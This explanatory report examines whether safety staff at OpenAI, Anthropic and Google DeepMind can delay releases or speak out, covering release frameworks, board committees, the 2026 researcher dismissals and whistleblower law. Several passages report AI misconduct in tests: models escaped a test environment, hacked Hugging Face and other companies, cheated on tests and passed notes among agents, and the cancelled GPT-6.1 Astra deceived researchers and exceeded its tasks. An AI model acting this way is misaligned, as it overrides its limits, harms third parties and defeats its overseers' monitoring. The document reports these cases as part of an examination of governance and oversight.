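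The bias can also run the other way. Mądry and Candela each stopped leading OpenAI's Preparedness team but stayed at the company, so neither appears in a list of resignations. Some unhappy people keep quiet because of a contract or because they hope to return, and others soften what they say. Obsolete suggests that Brundage might have been so polite because a leaver who thinks a company can still improve will want good people to replace him, while one who thinks it is beyond reform loses nothing by frightening off future safety staff. On this reasoning, the mildest farewell letters could come from people with serious criticisms.

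Concern is also much more common than resignation. According to Korbak and colleagues, 394 OpenAI employees signed the "Pacing the Frontier" petition, and few of them can have resigned over their concerns. The three dismissed researchers are also useful witnesses because they did not choose to leave. They wrote that they were "immensely proud" to have worked at OpenAI and feared that their dismissal would damage an open culture. If the company had not fired them, the public would probably never have heard their praise or their criticism.

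A fairer method would start with everyone on a safety team on a given date, then check a year later who was still there, who had moved to other work and who had left the field. Kokotajlo's estimate takes roughly this form, so it is better evidence than a collection of letters. Outsiders could do something similar for several companies using the author lists on papers, though they would miss staff who never publish.

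A safety team that keeps all its members does not prove that its company is committed to safety. People may stay because their shares are worth too much to give up, or because nobody asks them to approve anything difficult. A team without influence can be stable because executives have no reason to fight it. Google's severe-risk team was growing under settled leadership in 2024. Yet Obsolete reported in April 2025 that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro, by many accounts the most capable model in the world, and had still not published a safety report for it.

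## Whether safety staff can delay or stop a model

At OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, safety staff measure what a model can do and recommend safeguards, but executives or a review panel decide whether to release it. If the decision-makers reject the advice, the release goes ahead unless someone above them steps in. Safety staff therefore influence releases mainly by persuasion, though a published rule can make some of their findings hard to ignore. Since August 2026, some OpenAI staff have also had the narrower power to halt a suspicious training run.

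### From test result to release at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of dangerous ability: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, hacking, and speeding up AI research. It deals only with severe harm, meaning thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Each ability has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model rated High would make an existing danger significantly worse, for example by automating attacks on reasonably well-defended computers. OpenAI may build such a model but must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model rated Critical would create a new kind of danger, for example by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI must have safeguards for such a model even during development.

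The path from a test to a release has five steps:

1. Staff run automated tests and compare the results with scores fixed in advance. They send a Capabilities Report to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders from several departments.
2. The group judges whether the model has crossed a threshold, or orders a closer study, such as a laboratory trial or an assessment by outside experts.
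3. If the model has crossed one, staff write a Safeguards Report. It lists the ways the harm could happen, what would prevent each, how well those measures work and what risk remains.
4. The group recommends release, asks for more testing, or recommends stronger safeguards or a more limited release.
5. OpenAI's leadership, meaning the chief executive or someone he appoints, makes the final decision. A committee of the board oversees it.

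The advisory group has some authority in the early steps. It approves the descriptions of how each kind of harm might occur and decides whether a borderline model falls under the framework. It can also rate a model as High based on its overall judgement of the evidence. If executives then released the model without safeguards, they would be breaking a published promise.

At the last step, the group can only advise, because leadership may approve or reject its recommendations. Under the framework, the group should also make its demands "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible". This is sensible for a small fault, but it encourages the group to attach conditions to a launch it might otherwise oppose.

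OpenAI may also lower its own requirements if another company releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that this has happened, judge that lowering the requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change. It must also keep its safeguards stricter than the other company's. A safety researcher could argue that OpenAI has not met these conditions, but cannot veto the change.

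### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's board created its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, shortly after Sutskever and Leike resigned. Altman was initially a member, so he helped oversee his own decisions. He left in September 2024, when the committee became an independent body chaired by Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University. OpenAI said then that the committee could delay a release until the company had addressed safety concerns.

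Accounts of the committee's power differ. Сизов (2026), in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*, relays a TechCrunch report that the committee has the final say over whether OpenAI releases a new model. Under the Preparedness Framework, leadership decides and the committee oversees. Both can be accurate, since the committee may be able to stop a release that executives have approved. But if the committee does nothing, the launch goes ahead, so its members have to spot a problem in time, and they depend largely on the company's executives for information.

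The committee's power has some outside protection. In October 2025, OpenAI needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware not to oppose its restructuring, and it agreed with them that the committee would stay under the non-profit and could halt a release even when the company's own risk thresholds allowed it. OpenAI can rewrite its framework whenever it likes, but quietly abolishing this power would break a commitment to two state governments. The safety staff who test the models have no such protection for their role.

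Paul Christiano joined the committee in September 2026. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, and described these figures as rough statements of belief. He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He thought developers could do a lot on their own, including slowing down where necessary, but that reaching that level would require national and international coordination.

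The committee already had technical expertise in Kolter. Christiano has a career in alignment and a published estimate of the danger, which would make it awkward for him to approve a launch he thought reckless. Ammon News' *OpenAI adds a prominent AI doomer to its board of directors* (2026) notes that he joined while OpenAI faced renewed scrutiny over agents that had broken out of their restraints. Kolter had not commented publicly on those incidents. Christiano wrote that he was neither endorsing nor criticising OpenAI's safety practices by joining, and that outsiders should judge every developer by "externally verifiable behavior and results". By that standard, his appointment will be evidence of stronger oversight only when the committee does something outsiders can see.

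### Anthropic's officer and trust

Under the 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the chief executive and a safety official, the Responsible Scaling Officer, together decided whether a model's safeguards were good enough. They then had to tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before going ahead. Staff could report possible breaches of the policy to the officer anonymously.

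This gives the officer more power than OpenAI's advisory group has, because an officer who shares a decision can refuse to make it. The co-founders who have held the post are hard to dismiss, which helps them stay independent, but they also own large stakes in the company. The researchers who run the tests still have to convince the officer.

The trust is a group of people with no financial stake in Anthropic who can elect a majority of the company's directors. It doesn't approve individual models. If the trustees thought a launch was reckless, they would mainly have to respond by electing directors who would restrain or replace the chief executive, and the model might be on sale long before they had finished. Anthropic acknowledged in 2023 that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

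In April 2026, Anthropic authorised the trust to request an outside review of the company's Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers. The company must also now brief the trust regularly. The trustees can reject a reviewer they think too lenient, which gives reviewers less reason to soften their criticism. However, neither the trustees nor the reviewers can veto a launch.

Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pausing development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level of danger, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic rolled back this commitment in February 2026. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes the new policy's reason: if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, this "could result in a world that is less safe".

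That argument is reasonable, since a pause by the most careful company may do little more than send its customers to a less careful one. But the change weakens the safety staff's position. Under the old policy, a researcher who thought the safeguards inadequate could point out that the company had already promised to wait. Now she also has to argue that waiting would make the world safer, which depends on what competitors do and is much harder to show.

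Anthropic (2026) said that, in return, the new version would make its decisions more transparent and accountable, and the trust's power over reviewers fits that aim. The company calls the framework voluntary, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists five versions between 24 February and 8 July. Frequent revision lets Anthropic correct mistakes, but employees who rely on a rule can't be sure it will still exist when they need it.

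### Google DeepMind's review forum

According to Google's *AI responsibility update 2026* (2026), Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum approves model releases. Google also has an AGI Futures Council of senior managers and members of Alphabet's board.

When a model reaches a critical level of capability, its developers must write a safety case arguing that they have reduced severe risks to an acceptable level. ConductAtlas' *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework* explains that an "appropriate corporate governance body" must approve this case before general release. On paper, this is a stronger check than oversight of a decision that executives have already made, because the body can block the launch by withholding approval.

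How strong the panel's review is in practice depends on who sits on the panel. A panel of product managers could approve every safety case, while one that gave each safety researcher a veto might approve very few. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a critique of the latest version of the framework, welcomes the stricter security standards but calls the new section on governance thin. It also objects that Google still relies on internal judgement with little accountability to outsiders.

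| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who recommends | Safety Advisory Group | Staff who assess the model and its safeguards | Developers who write the safety case |
| Who decides | Chief executive or his appointee | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer (2025 version) | Launch Review forum |
| Who can overrule | Board's Safety and Security Committee | Board, a majority of which the trust can elect | Google's senior management |
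| Who can change the rules | OpenAI's leadership, under the board | Board, after consulting the trust (2025 version) | Google |

No safety researcher at any of the three companies has a power comparable to an engineer's seal, which an employer cannot override or take away.

### The OpenAI board in November 2023

Formal power over a company can also fail when somebody uses it. On 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI's non-profit, which controlled the whole company, dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Four of the six directors (Sutskever, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo) supported the decision, which did not require anyone else's permission.

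Microsoft soon offered jobs to Altman and any OpenAI employee who wanted to follow him, which made the staff's threat to leave more credible. Sutskever himself signed their letter. Many employees also expected to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the crisis put that deal at risk. Altman returned, and Toner and McCauley left the board.

Accounts differ on whether the board dismissed Altman over safety. OpenAI hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate, and reported in March 2024 that the cause was a breakdown of trust, not concern about product safety or the pace of development. Two months later, Toner said that Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. In one example from *The Optimist*, the journalist Keach Hagey's 2025 biography of Altman, he told the board that a safety panel run jointly with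 Microsoft had approved three additions to GPT-4, but when Toner asked for the paperwork, she found that the panel had approved only one.

If Toner and Hagey are right, WilmerHale's finding is compatible with a serious safety problem. The directors could not oversee safety if they could not believe what the chief executive told them about it, even though they were not trying to stop a particular model. They also told employees almost nothing about their reasons, so employees had little cause to take their side.

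The current committee has a better chance of enforcing a decision, because delaying one model is much less drastic than dismissing a popular chief executive, and fewer employees would resign over it. But the committee still needs accurate information and staff who are willing to carry out its orders.

### Harm before release

The models responsible for the Hugging Face incident were still in testing, so it did not result from a bad release decision. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment while it was measuring their hacking ability. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, they broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems as well as Hugging Face's. Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*, adds that they were trying to cheat on the test, that agents had been passing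 notes to one another for months beforehand, and that they had also breached a second company.

OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to test the models' full capabilities, and its monitoring failed to flag what they were doing. Anthropic's models hacked three companies during Anthropic's tests, which ran without the monitoring it uses on its public versions. Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, told reporters that models inside the companies "haven't necessarily gone through a bunch of safety testing".

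A veto over releases would not have prevented any of this. OpenAI's framework required protection against misaligned models before a model rated High for hacking could be used internally on a large scale. But the most elaborate steps, which include reports and recommendations, take place in the lead-up to a launch, and by then a model may already have been connected to the company's computers for months.

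In August OpenAI acknowledged that it had focused its monitoring on the training runs and internal uses it considered most dangerous, and had not covered every run in which a model could use tools. By mid-August it required monitoring of all reinforcement-learning runs and all tests involving tools for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra, the model then in development, it also required monitoring of every use with tools.

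OpenAI also gave its staff something close to the right to decide whether a run continues. If the monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. Unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are "expected to pause the activity". Safety staff therefore no longer have to prove that a run is dangerous before it stops.

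By November, OpenAI could stop research jobs much faster. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that jobs now stop producing output within 35 seconds of an instruction to stop, and that training halts automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet. In the failure David Robinson described, a person took two and a half hours to end a run.

This power has limits. The research team, which wants the run to continue, shares the decision about whether an alarm is false. OpenAI has not said who may restart a run over others' objections. The power also applies only to specific suspicious events, so it would not help a researcher who saw no alarm but thought the model was too poorly understood to sell.

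### The August slowdown

OpenAI's own rules were tested in August 2026. After a few days of internal evaluations and expert assessments, the company concluded on the evening of 6 August that it could not rule out a Critical level of hacking ability in Astra. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) and said it was pausing any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements.

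The people who tested the model seem to have made the finding, since SiliconANGLE attributes it to OpenAI's researchers. The Next Web pointed out that OpenAI had not said who ordered the slowdown, and the company's two announcements that month named no decision-maker. Under the framework, OpenAI's leadership would have made the final decision. The company had reportedly broken up its Preparedness team days earlier, though it denied this, so it was also unclear who was responsible for the original rating.

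On 18 August OpenAI said it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and that its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold. A significant number of Astra jobs were also waiting to move to more secure systems, with safety and alignment work due to move first. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no figure. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the company had never before paused any part of its development over safety.

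The pause was narrower than the framework suggests. For a model rated Critical at hacking, the rule was to "halt further development" until OpenAI had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but Astra reached it first. OpenAI stopped the work that failed its new requirements and let the rest continue. It could argue that setting those requirements counted as specifying the safeguards, which was all the rule required before development could resume.

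*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 18 August that the company was revising the framework. There are good reasons to revise rules written before anyone had built such a model. But OpenAI was setting the standard for Astra while preparing to sell Astra, and nobody outside the company had to agree that the standard was high enough.

OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating in *Path to Astra* on 1 September and released the model two days later. Its *Safety overview* (2026) calls Astra the most capable model the company had ever broadly deployed and describes much stronger protections against harmful hacking. The release came 27 days after the slowdown notice, but outsiders cannot tell how much of that time was delay without knowing the original launch date.

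Executives may not have needed much persuading. Earlier in the week of the announcement, Michael Dalton, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, had told a security conference that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security", according to Axios. An attack by the company's own models had just become public, and OpenAI told the White House about its plans before the slowdown was reported. The framework probably still mattered, because it had established in advance that a Critical rating should interrupt development. An executive who wanted to continue would have had to explain why the company was ignoring its own rule in the month after the Hugging Face disclosure.

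### The shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

Seven weeks later, OpenAI canceled the launch of a model. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the company had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. The model was meant to be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help. In internal tests, it failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks.

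OpenAI confirmed on 28 September that the model did not meet its safety standards and would not be released. Its annual developer conference was the next day, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Cancels New Model Release Over Safety Concerns* (2026), so the timing was embarrassing. Staff running the tests found the problem, but again OpenAI did not say who had recommended or decided on the cancellation. Christiano had been on the board's committee for nearly three weeks, but there is no public sign of whether the committee took part.

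OpenAI lost the use of a finished model, but shelving it did not take the company out of the market. Its customers already had GPT-6 Astra, which was less than a month old. On 26 October OpenAI published a safety report for GPT-6.1 Terra, which has the same version number as the shelved model, and its *Safety* page also lists GPT-6.1 Sol among its latest models.

This is stronger evidence of restraint than the August slowdown in one respect, because OpenAI withheld the model instead of releasing it a few weeks later. But it is weaker in another, because sales staff could have wanted to withhold the model for commercial reasons. A model that ignores instructions and opens applications without permission is also a bad product, and customers who let it work unattended would soon have complained. Astra's hacking ability was a harder case, because skill at finding security flaws makes a model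 more valuable to many buyers as well as more dangerous.

OpenAI was also still under pressure from recent failures. Gioino reports that in the week before the cancellation, the company disclosed another escape from a test environment and paused training for the second time in three months.

### Authority or agreement

Employees have described launches in which safety testing had to fit the schedule. In July 2024 The Washington Post reported that OpenAI's staff had squeezed the safety tests for GPT-4o into about a week, and that managers had planned the launch party before anyone knew whether the model was safe to release. OpenAI said it had not cut corners, but conceded that the launch was stressful for its teams. The staff completed the tests but lacked the power to delay the launch when they needed more time.

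Robinson's complaint in October 2026 was similar. Constantin quotes him as saying that his former colleagues were smart and hard-working, but that the company was sprinting "from one launch to the next" and failed to take the care he thought necessary. The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra that week is consistent with his complaint, because a company can hold back a model that plainly fails its tests and still give its staff too little time to find less obvious faults. Cancelled launches are therefore poor evidence about release pressure, which causes harm mainly by keeping people from finding reasons to cancel.

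In both 2026 cases, safety findings changed what OpenAI did, which counts against the claim that the company's testing is only for show. But the executives seem to have agreed with the findings, so neither case shows what would happen if they disagreed. Evidence from other companies is no clearer. When Anthropic released a safer version of Mythos, its strongest model at hacking, in June 2026, its head of product management told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative". Customers did not learn whether Anthropic's safety staff had asked for more caution than they got.

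Only a launch that executives wanted and safety staff blocked would show that safety staff have authority. No such case is public at any of the three companies. Such a disagreement may have happened in private, with either outcome. OpenAI's framework already requires the company to record the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations and reasoning, and employees may ask for a summary. If OpenAI published the group's recommendation with each system card (the report on tests and risks that accompanies a model), outsiders could see how often leadership overruled the group and whether the model went on sale anyway.

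## Whether safety staff can dissent and speak to outsiders

A safety researcher who cannot stop a launch can still object to it, whether to her manager or a director, or to an outside evaluator, a regulator or a newspaper. Since 2020, several AI companies have dismissed researchers who had objected in one or more of these ways. The companies nearly always said the researcher had broken a rule, usually one about confidential information, and outsiders have rarely had enough evidence to tell whether that was the real reason.

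### Google's AI ethics leads

Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell co-led Google's AI ethics team. In 2020 they and several colleagues wrote a paper on the risks of large language models, including their energy use, the prejudices they absorb from training data, and readers' tendency to mistake fluent text for understanding. A manager told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the Google employees' names. She asked who had reviewed it and why they objected, and said that if Google did not answer, she would agree on a date to leave. She also criticised the company in an email to an internal group. On 2 December Google told her that it accepted her resignation, effective immediately. Gebru said she had not resigned and that Google had fired her.

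Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, said the paper ignored relevant work and had reached reviewers with a day's notice instead of the required two weeks. Colleagues replied that Google rarely enforced that deadline. Mitchell then used a program to search her own messages for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru. In February 2021 Google fired her too, saying she had copied confidential files and other employees' private data out of the company.

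More than 2,000 Google employees signed a protest, and the company promised to revise its review of sensitive papers. The disputed paper appeared at a conference in March 2021. Google still decided what its researchers could publish, and they had learned from the dispute that the company might suddenly enforce a neglected rule against a paper that criticised an important technology. Gebru and Mitchell worked on ethics rather than existential safety, so their case is better evidence about research freedom at Google than about its tolerance for warnings of catastrophe.

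### OpenAI's firings and exit contracts in 2024

In April 2024 OpenAI fired two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* cites a report by The Information that Aschenbrenner was an ally of Ilya Sutskever, who had joined the attempt to remove Sam Altman five months earlier. Aschenbrenner worked on the Superalignment team, while Izmailov worked on AI reasoning and had spent some time on safety. OpenAI had investigated internally, but Silicon UK noted at the time that it was unclear what the two had allegedly leaked.

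In a podcast interview that June, Aschenbrenner said he had written a memo arguing that OpenAI's security was too weak to stop foreign spies from stealing its models, and had shared it with board members after a serious security incident. He said managers gave him a formal warning and later told him that the memo was a major reason they fired him instead of warning him again. By his account, the alleged leak was a document about preparing for AGI, which he had sent to three outside researchers for comment after removing the details he thought sensitive. OpenAI denied firing him for raising concerns.

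The firings did not visibly change OpenAI's rules, but they left its researchers unsure whether they could ask an outside expert to comment on a draft, because Aschenbrenner had believed this was normal practice.

A month later, Kelsey Piper of Vox revealed how OpenAI kept former employees quiet. The company paid staff partly in equity, and those who left had about 60 days to sign a general release or risk losing equity they had already earned. The release included a non-disparagement agreement with no end date, and signatories could not reveal that it existed. A former researcher could therefore lose much of her wealth for criticising OpenAI, even if she used only public information. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign, and believed he was giving up about 85% of his family's net worth.

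Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he was embarrassed not to have known about the clause allowing it to do so. Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman, that contained such terms. Within days, OpenAI removed non-disparagement terms from its standard exit papers and released former employees from their non-disparagement agreements, except where those agreements were mutual.

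Anthropic also included non-disparagement terms in some of its severance agreements. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, acknowledged this in July 2024 and told those who had signed them that they could speak. Only OpenAI, however, is documented as having threatened equity that people had already earned.

Ending these contracts had a larger practical effect than any other change of the period. David Robinson and the three researchers OpenAI fired in 2026 all criticised the company within days of leaving. Under the old terms, each would first have had to weigh speaking publicly against the money they could have lost.

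### The "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of frontier labs published an open letter titled "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Eleven had worked at OpenAI and two at Google DeepMind. Six withheld their names, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws mainly protect people who report illegal acts, while many of the dangers of AI were perfectly legal. They asked the companies to make four commitments:

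1. Not to forbid criticism over risks, or punish it by withholding money the critic has already earned.
2. To let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. To let current and former staff discuss risks in public as long as they protect trade secrets.
4. Not to retaliate against someone who publishes confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

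The fourth commitment is the hardest for a company to accept, because an employee may misjudge the danger and nobody can take back a published method for defeating a safeguard. But without this commitment, the company controls every channel for raising concerns, and an employee who has been ignored in all of them must choose between silence and dismissal. The second commitment would make the fourth less necessary, since an independent body with technical staff could examine confidential evidence without publishing it.

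Companies did not adopt the four commitments as a package. OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns later in 2024. The Future of Life Institute found in its 2025 safety index that no other company it assessed had published a full one. The letter's argument about dangers that are legal had more influence on lawmakers. A 2025 California law protects some employees who report a danger even if nobody has broken a law.

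### The dismissals of October 2026

The Wall Street Journal reported on 1 October 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. In its first statement, the company accused them of having "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". It later told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI did not say which employee had committed which violation, and did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident.

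A week later the three researchers published a letter to three groups that oversee or advise on safety at OpenAI, including the board's Safety and Security Committee. Each researcher also gave a separate account on X.

Korbak, METR's contact during the Hugging Face investigation, wrote that OpenAI's head of safety called him into a meeting and told him the company no longer trusted him, and that a security guard then took his badge and walked him out. He says OpenAI told him the reason only orally, and that it was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he replied. In the letter, Korbak and colleagues add that OpenAI was still writing its policies for such investigations during this one, and that he tried to follow them as they stood at the time.

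Wang said OpenAI had accused her of accessing an executive's email. She had permission to access it to help with recruiting. When she no longer needed access, she asked the IT department to remove it, but IT failed to do so. Because her inbox mixed the executive's messages with her own, she opened a sensitive one by accident. She said she told the executive within minutes and asked IT again to end her access.

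Balesni had been seeking agreement among AI companies to keep their models' reasoning readable enough to monitor, which required sharing material with people outside OpenAI. He says that board members and senior executives knew of the work, and that he consulted his managers and removed sensitive details before sharing anything. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), he believes OpenAI fired all three researchers for putting safety above its near-term corporate interests.

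The researchers also denied two rumours. The first was that they had given The Information the material for a 1 September article about a less monitorable technique behind Astra. They said the article had damaged their efforts to get companies to limit such techniques. The second was about a board-level memo that someone had allegedly shared. They said OpenAI had never asked them about it, so they had been unable to respond.

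CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) quotes OpenAI's 9 October statement that "a thorough investigation found they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026) adds that the company claimed to have found "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the three had disclosed. OpenAI denied ever firing anyone for raising concerns and praised all three for their willingness to challenge ideas.

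### What the two accounts leave out

OpenAI has not published the findings of its investigation or the rules it believes the three broke. The researchers' letter does not reproduce Korbak's messages to METR, the material Balesni shared or the email Wang opened. There may be good reasons to keep some of this confidential, but without it nobody outside the dispute can compare what the researchers did with what the rules required.

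The simplest explanation is that OpenAI is right and the breaches were serious. OpenAI says it knows of conduct the three have not disclosed, and a company trying to prevent the theft of dangerous models has good reason to be strict. The researchers say OpenAI wanted to get rid of them because their outside contacts had become inconvenient. Their roles in the Hugging Face investigation and the work on monitoring make this plausible, although the email, as Wang describes it, has no obvious connection with either.

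Another possibility is that OpenAI tightened its rules after the September leak and applied the stricter standard to things its staff had been doing openly. This would explain why the company calls its policies clear while the researchers say they followed the norms of the time. It also fits their complaint that conduct considered normal in September was grounds for dismissal in October. If so, OpenAI may not have meant to punish dissent, but its remaining safety researchers would still have reason to avoid evaluators until they knew the new limits.

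Other cases have been just as hard to judge. In early 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive who had opposed plans to allow erotica on ChatGPT. KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week* reports that the company said it fired her for discriminating against a male colleague, and that she called the allegation "absolutely false". Her objection concerned product safety, but the difficulty is the same because she had both opposed a decision and been accused of misconduct, and only her employer had investigated the accusation.

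An established profession can judge its members' conduct somewhat independently of their employers. If a hospital accuses a doctor of breaking confidentiality, her licensing body can hold its own hearing, where she sees the charge and other doctors help to judge it. The hospital might still dismiss her, but a finding in her favour would help her get another job. Korbak had no comparable body to ask whether his messages to METR were proper.

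### The promise of employee-like access

Korbak and his colleagues feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as a reason to restrict outside evaluators. On 12 September Altman had promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Anthropic had already made a similar pledge. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI published principles for such assessments ten days after Altman's promise, including time for the company to fix problems before an assessor publishes them.

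METR's Hugging Face investigation is one example of the access outsiders had before this. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, worked on OpenAI's premises for a total of six days. In METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they wrote that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it.

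OpenAI continued with outside assessment after the firings, naming four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Mowshowitz and the assessors' own announcements give the main terms.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Known terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models might covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports |
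| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access; a second assessment, of monitoring, is planned |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's internal alignment tests | Six weeks from early December; no publication of results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some published |

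These terms are better than a quick test of a finished product. Assessors can see unreleased models, training records and some of the reasoning that OpenAI does not show its customers. Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that it is taking no payment for the work. It will give its full, unredacted findings to the board's Safety and Security Committee, and can also take complaints there.

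They still fall well short of what Altman promised. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to "employee-like" access. It has to ask OpenAI for anything beyond the initial terms, and OpenAI approves the people it sends. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, pointed out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

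Apollo's staff may talk freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. A worried engineer therefore cannot quietly describe a problem to Apollo, although such conversations could help assessors learn which records to request. OpenAI says assessors may ask to speak to more people, but an employee would then have to let the company know she has something to discuss.

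Apollo also cannot publish what an employee says unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. There is a reasonable argument for this rule, because an employee can be mistaken. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo is allowed to tell readers and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. Korbak called Altman's pledge "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". Mowshowitz agreed that OpenAI had not met the pledge but was glad to have the programme, which nobody had forced on the company. OpenAI had still not kept the promise by early December 2026, but it may yet keep part of it, because Transluce expects a broader assessment in early 2027, with details still to be settled.

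### Disagreement the companies have tolerated

Large numbers of OpenAI employees have publicly disagreed with their company. According to Korbak and colleagues, 394 of them signed "Pacing the Frontier", the 2026 petition that popularised Wang's term "pacing" in the debate over slowing AI development. OpenAI has not cited the petition as a reason for firing Wang. The company could hardly dismiss all 394 employees without damaging its own research, so each was safer than if they had signed alone.

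The petition also expressed an opinion about how the industry should proceed without revealing anything confidential, whereas Korbak and Balesni shared detailed information with outsiders. If OpenAI tolerates opinions but punishes careless handling of information, both the petition and the firings make sense. That would still be a significant restriction, because an opinion from inside a company is much less useful to the public than evidence of what its models have done.

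In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a senior employee leading alignment work at Anthropic, spoke out on his own. He publicly agreed with Jacob Coxon's parting accusation against the AI companies while keeping his job. Coxon had worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of text, so his departure does not show how Anthropic treated its safety staff. Hubinger's statement is more useful evidence because he endorsed a severe criticism of the industry without the freedom of someone who had already left.

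Hubinger was also a well-known researcher whose departure would have hurt Anthropic, and the company's leaders often warn about catastrophic risk themselves. A junior tester who disagreed with Anthropic about the safety of a particular model would be taking a greater risk, as would someone who revealed a test result to support her view. Neither the petition nor Hubinger's statement required the companies to tolerate that kind of dissent.

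### What the law protects

Most American employees work at will, so an employer can dismiss them for any reason the law does not forbid. The most relevant exception for AI safety researchers is California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a foundation model using more than 10^26 computing operations.

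SB 53's special protection covers only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". A researcher who tests models for hacking ability would almost certainly qualify. Someone who works on pretraining, as Coxon did, probably would not, even if she noticed the same danger. The provision does not mention contractors.

A covered employee may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, her manager, or a covered colleague with the authority to investigate or correct the problem. She must have reasonable cause to believe either that the developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" resulting from a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has violated the act's transparency rules.

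A risk counts as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also contribute to the incident by giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

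Large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel. They must update the person who made the report monthly, and officers and directors at least quarterly. This resembles part of what the "Right to Warn" signatories wanted, though the process stays inside the company.

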